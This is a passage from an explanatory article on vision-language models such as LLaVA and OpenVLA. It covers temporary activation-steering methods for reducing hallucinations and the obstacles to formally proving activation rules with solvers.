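Other methods avoid permanent changes. *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (2026) finds features in the image encoder that respond to a clean image but not to a noisy copy, and strengthens them while the model runs. *Hallucination-aware intermediate representation edit in large vision-language models* (2026) adds a small network that decides whether an input needs correction. Qiu and colleagues store human explanations in a separate collection, from which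 the model retrieves the relevant ones, and leave the neurons unchanged.

Temporary edits can have side effects too. In the experiment with the lamp, the author also swapped "car" for "plane" in LLaVA's activations. The description changed from a white car in a parking lot to a "plane in the sky with a white car in front of it", although the image showed no such sky. Swapping "dog" for "cat" worked better, since the model described a cat with the Dalmatian's spots.

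### What a proof would require

No one appears to have published a proof of an activation rule for a generative or robot-controlling VLM. The first difficulty is finding a postcondition that a solver can check. A solver cannot check "the caption contains no hallucination", for the same reason it cannot check other rules about correctness. "The robot completes its task" is also unsuitable, because it depends on the physical world as well as on the model.

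A solver could check a statement about the next token, such as "the next token is yes", because the model computes a score for every token. For LLaVA, Prophecy's procedure would need 31,999 queries, one for each rival token in the vocabulary. Some of these statements would also be useless as postconditions. LLaVA answered yes to the question about the lamp whether or not there was a lamp, so a rule with no conditions would have predicted its answer perfectly. For OpenVLA, which writes movements as tokens, a natural postcondition would be a limit on the next movement. A statement about a whole answer is much harder to prove, because each token depends on the ones before it.

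The rule also needs a fixed place in the model, although questions and answers vary in length. The last question token is a good candidate because it exists for every question, has only a few thousand activations per layer, and gave the best predictions in HALP. A rule on its final-layer activations would be easy to prove, since they determine the first token of the answer through little more than a weighted sum for each vocabulary entry. But the rule would mostly restate the scores these sums produce, as the rule for the digit 5 did.

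A rule at an earlier layer could reveal more, but conditions on one token's activations no longer determine the answer, because attention in the later layers also uses the activations of other tokens, including image tokens. The rule would have to constrain those activations too, or the solver would have to allow every value they could take.

Solvers can't yet do this for large models. Rezazadeh and Davoodi note that one exact method works only for sparsemax, an alternative to the softmax in standard attention, and that methods which track whole sets of activations have not been demonstrated on dense softmax attention at scale. For large language models, they find other kinds of guarantees. Some cover a filter around the model, some are statistical, and some come from enforcing rules on the model's outputs or actions while it runs. These can be useful in practice, but none proves what the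 network will do for every input that matches an activation rule.

The same obstacles apply to using rules as intermediate steps in longer proofs or as specifications, and neither use seems to have been tried on these models. A specification for each class, like those for handwritten digits, would also need a fixed set of answers, which is available for yes-or-no questions but not for open-ended captions.
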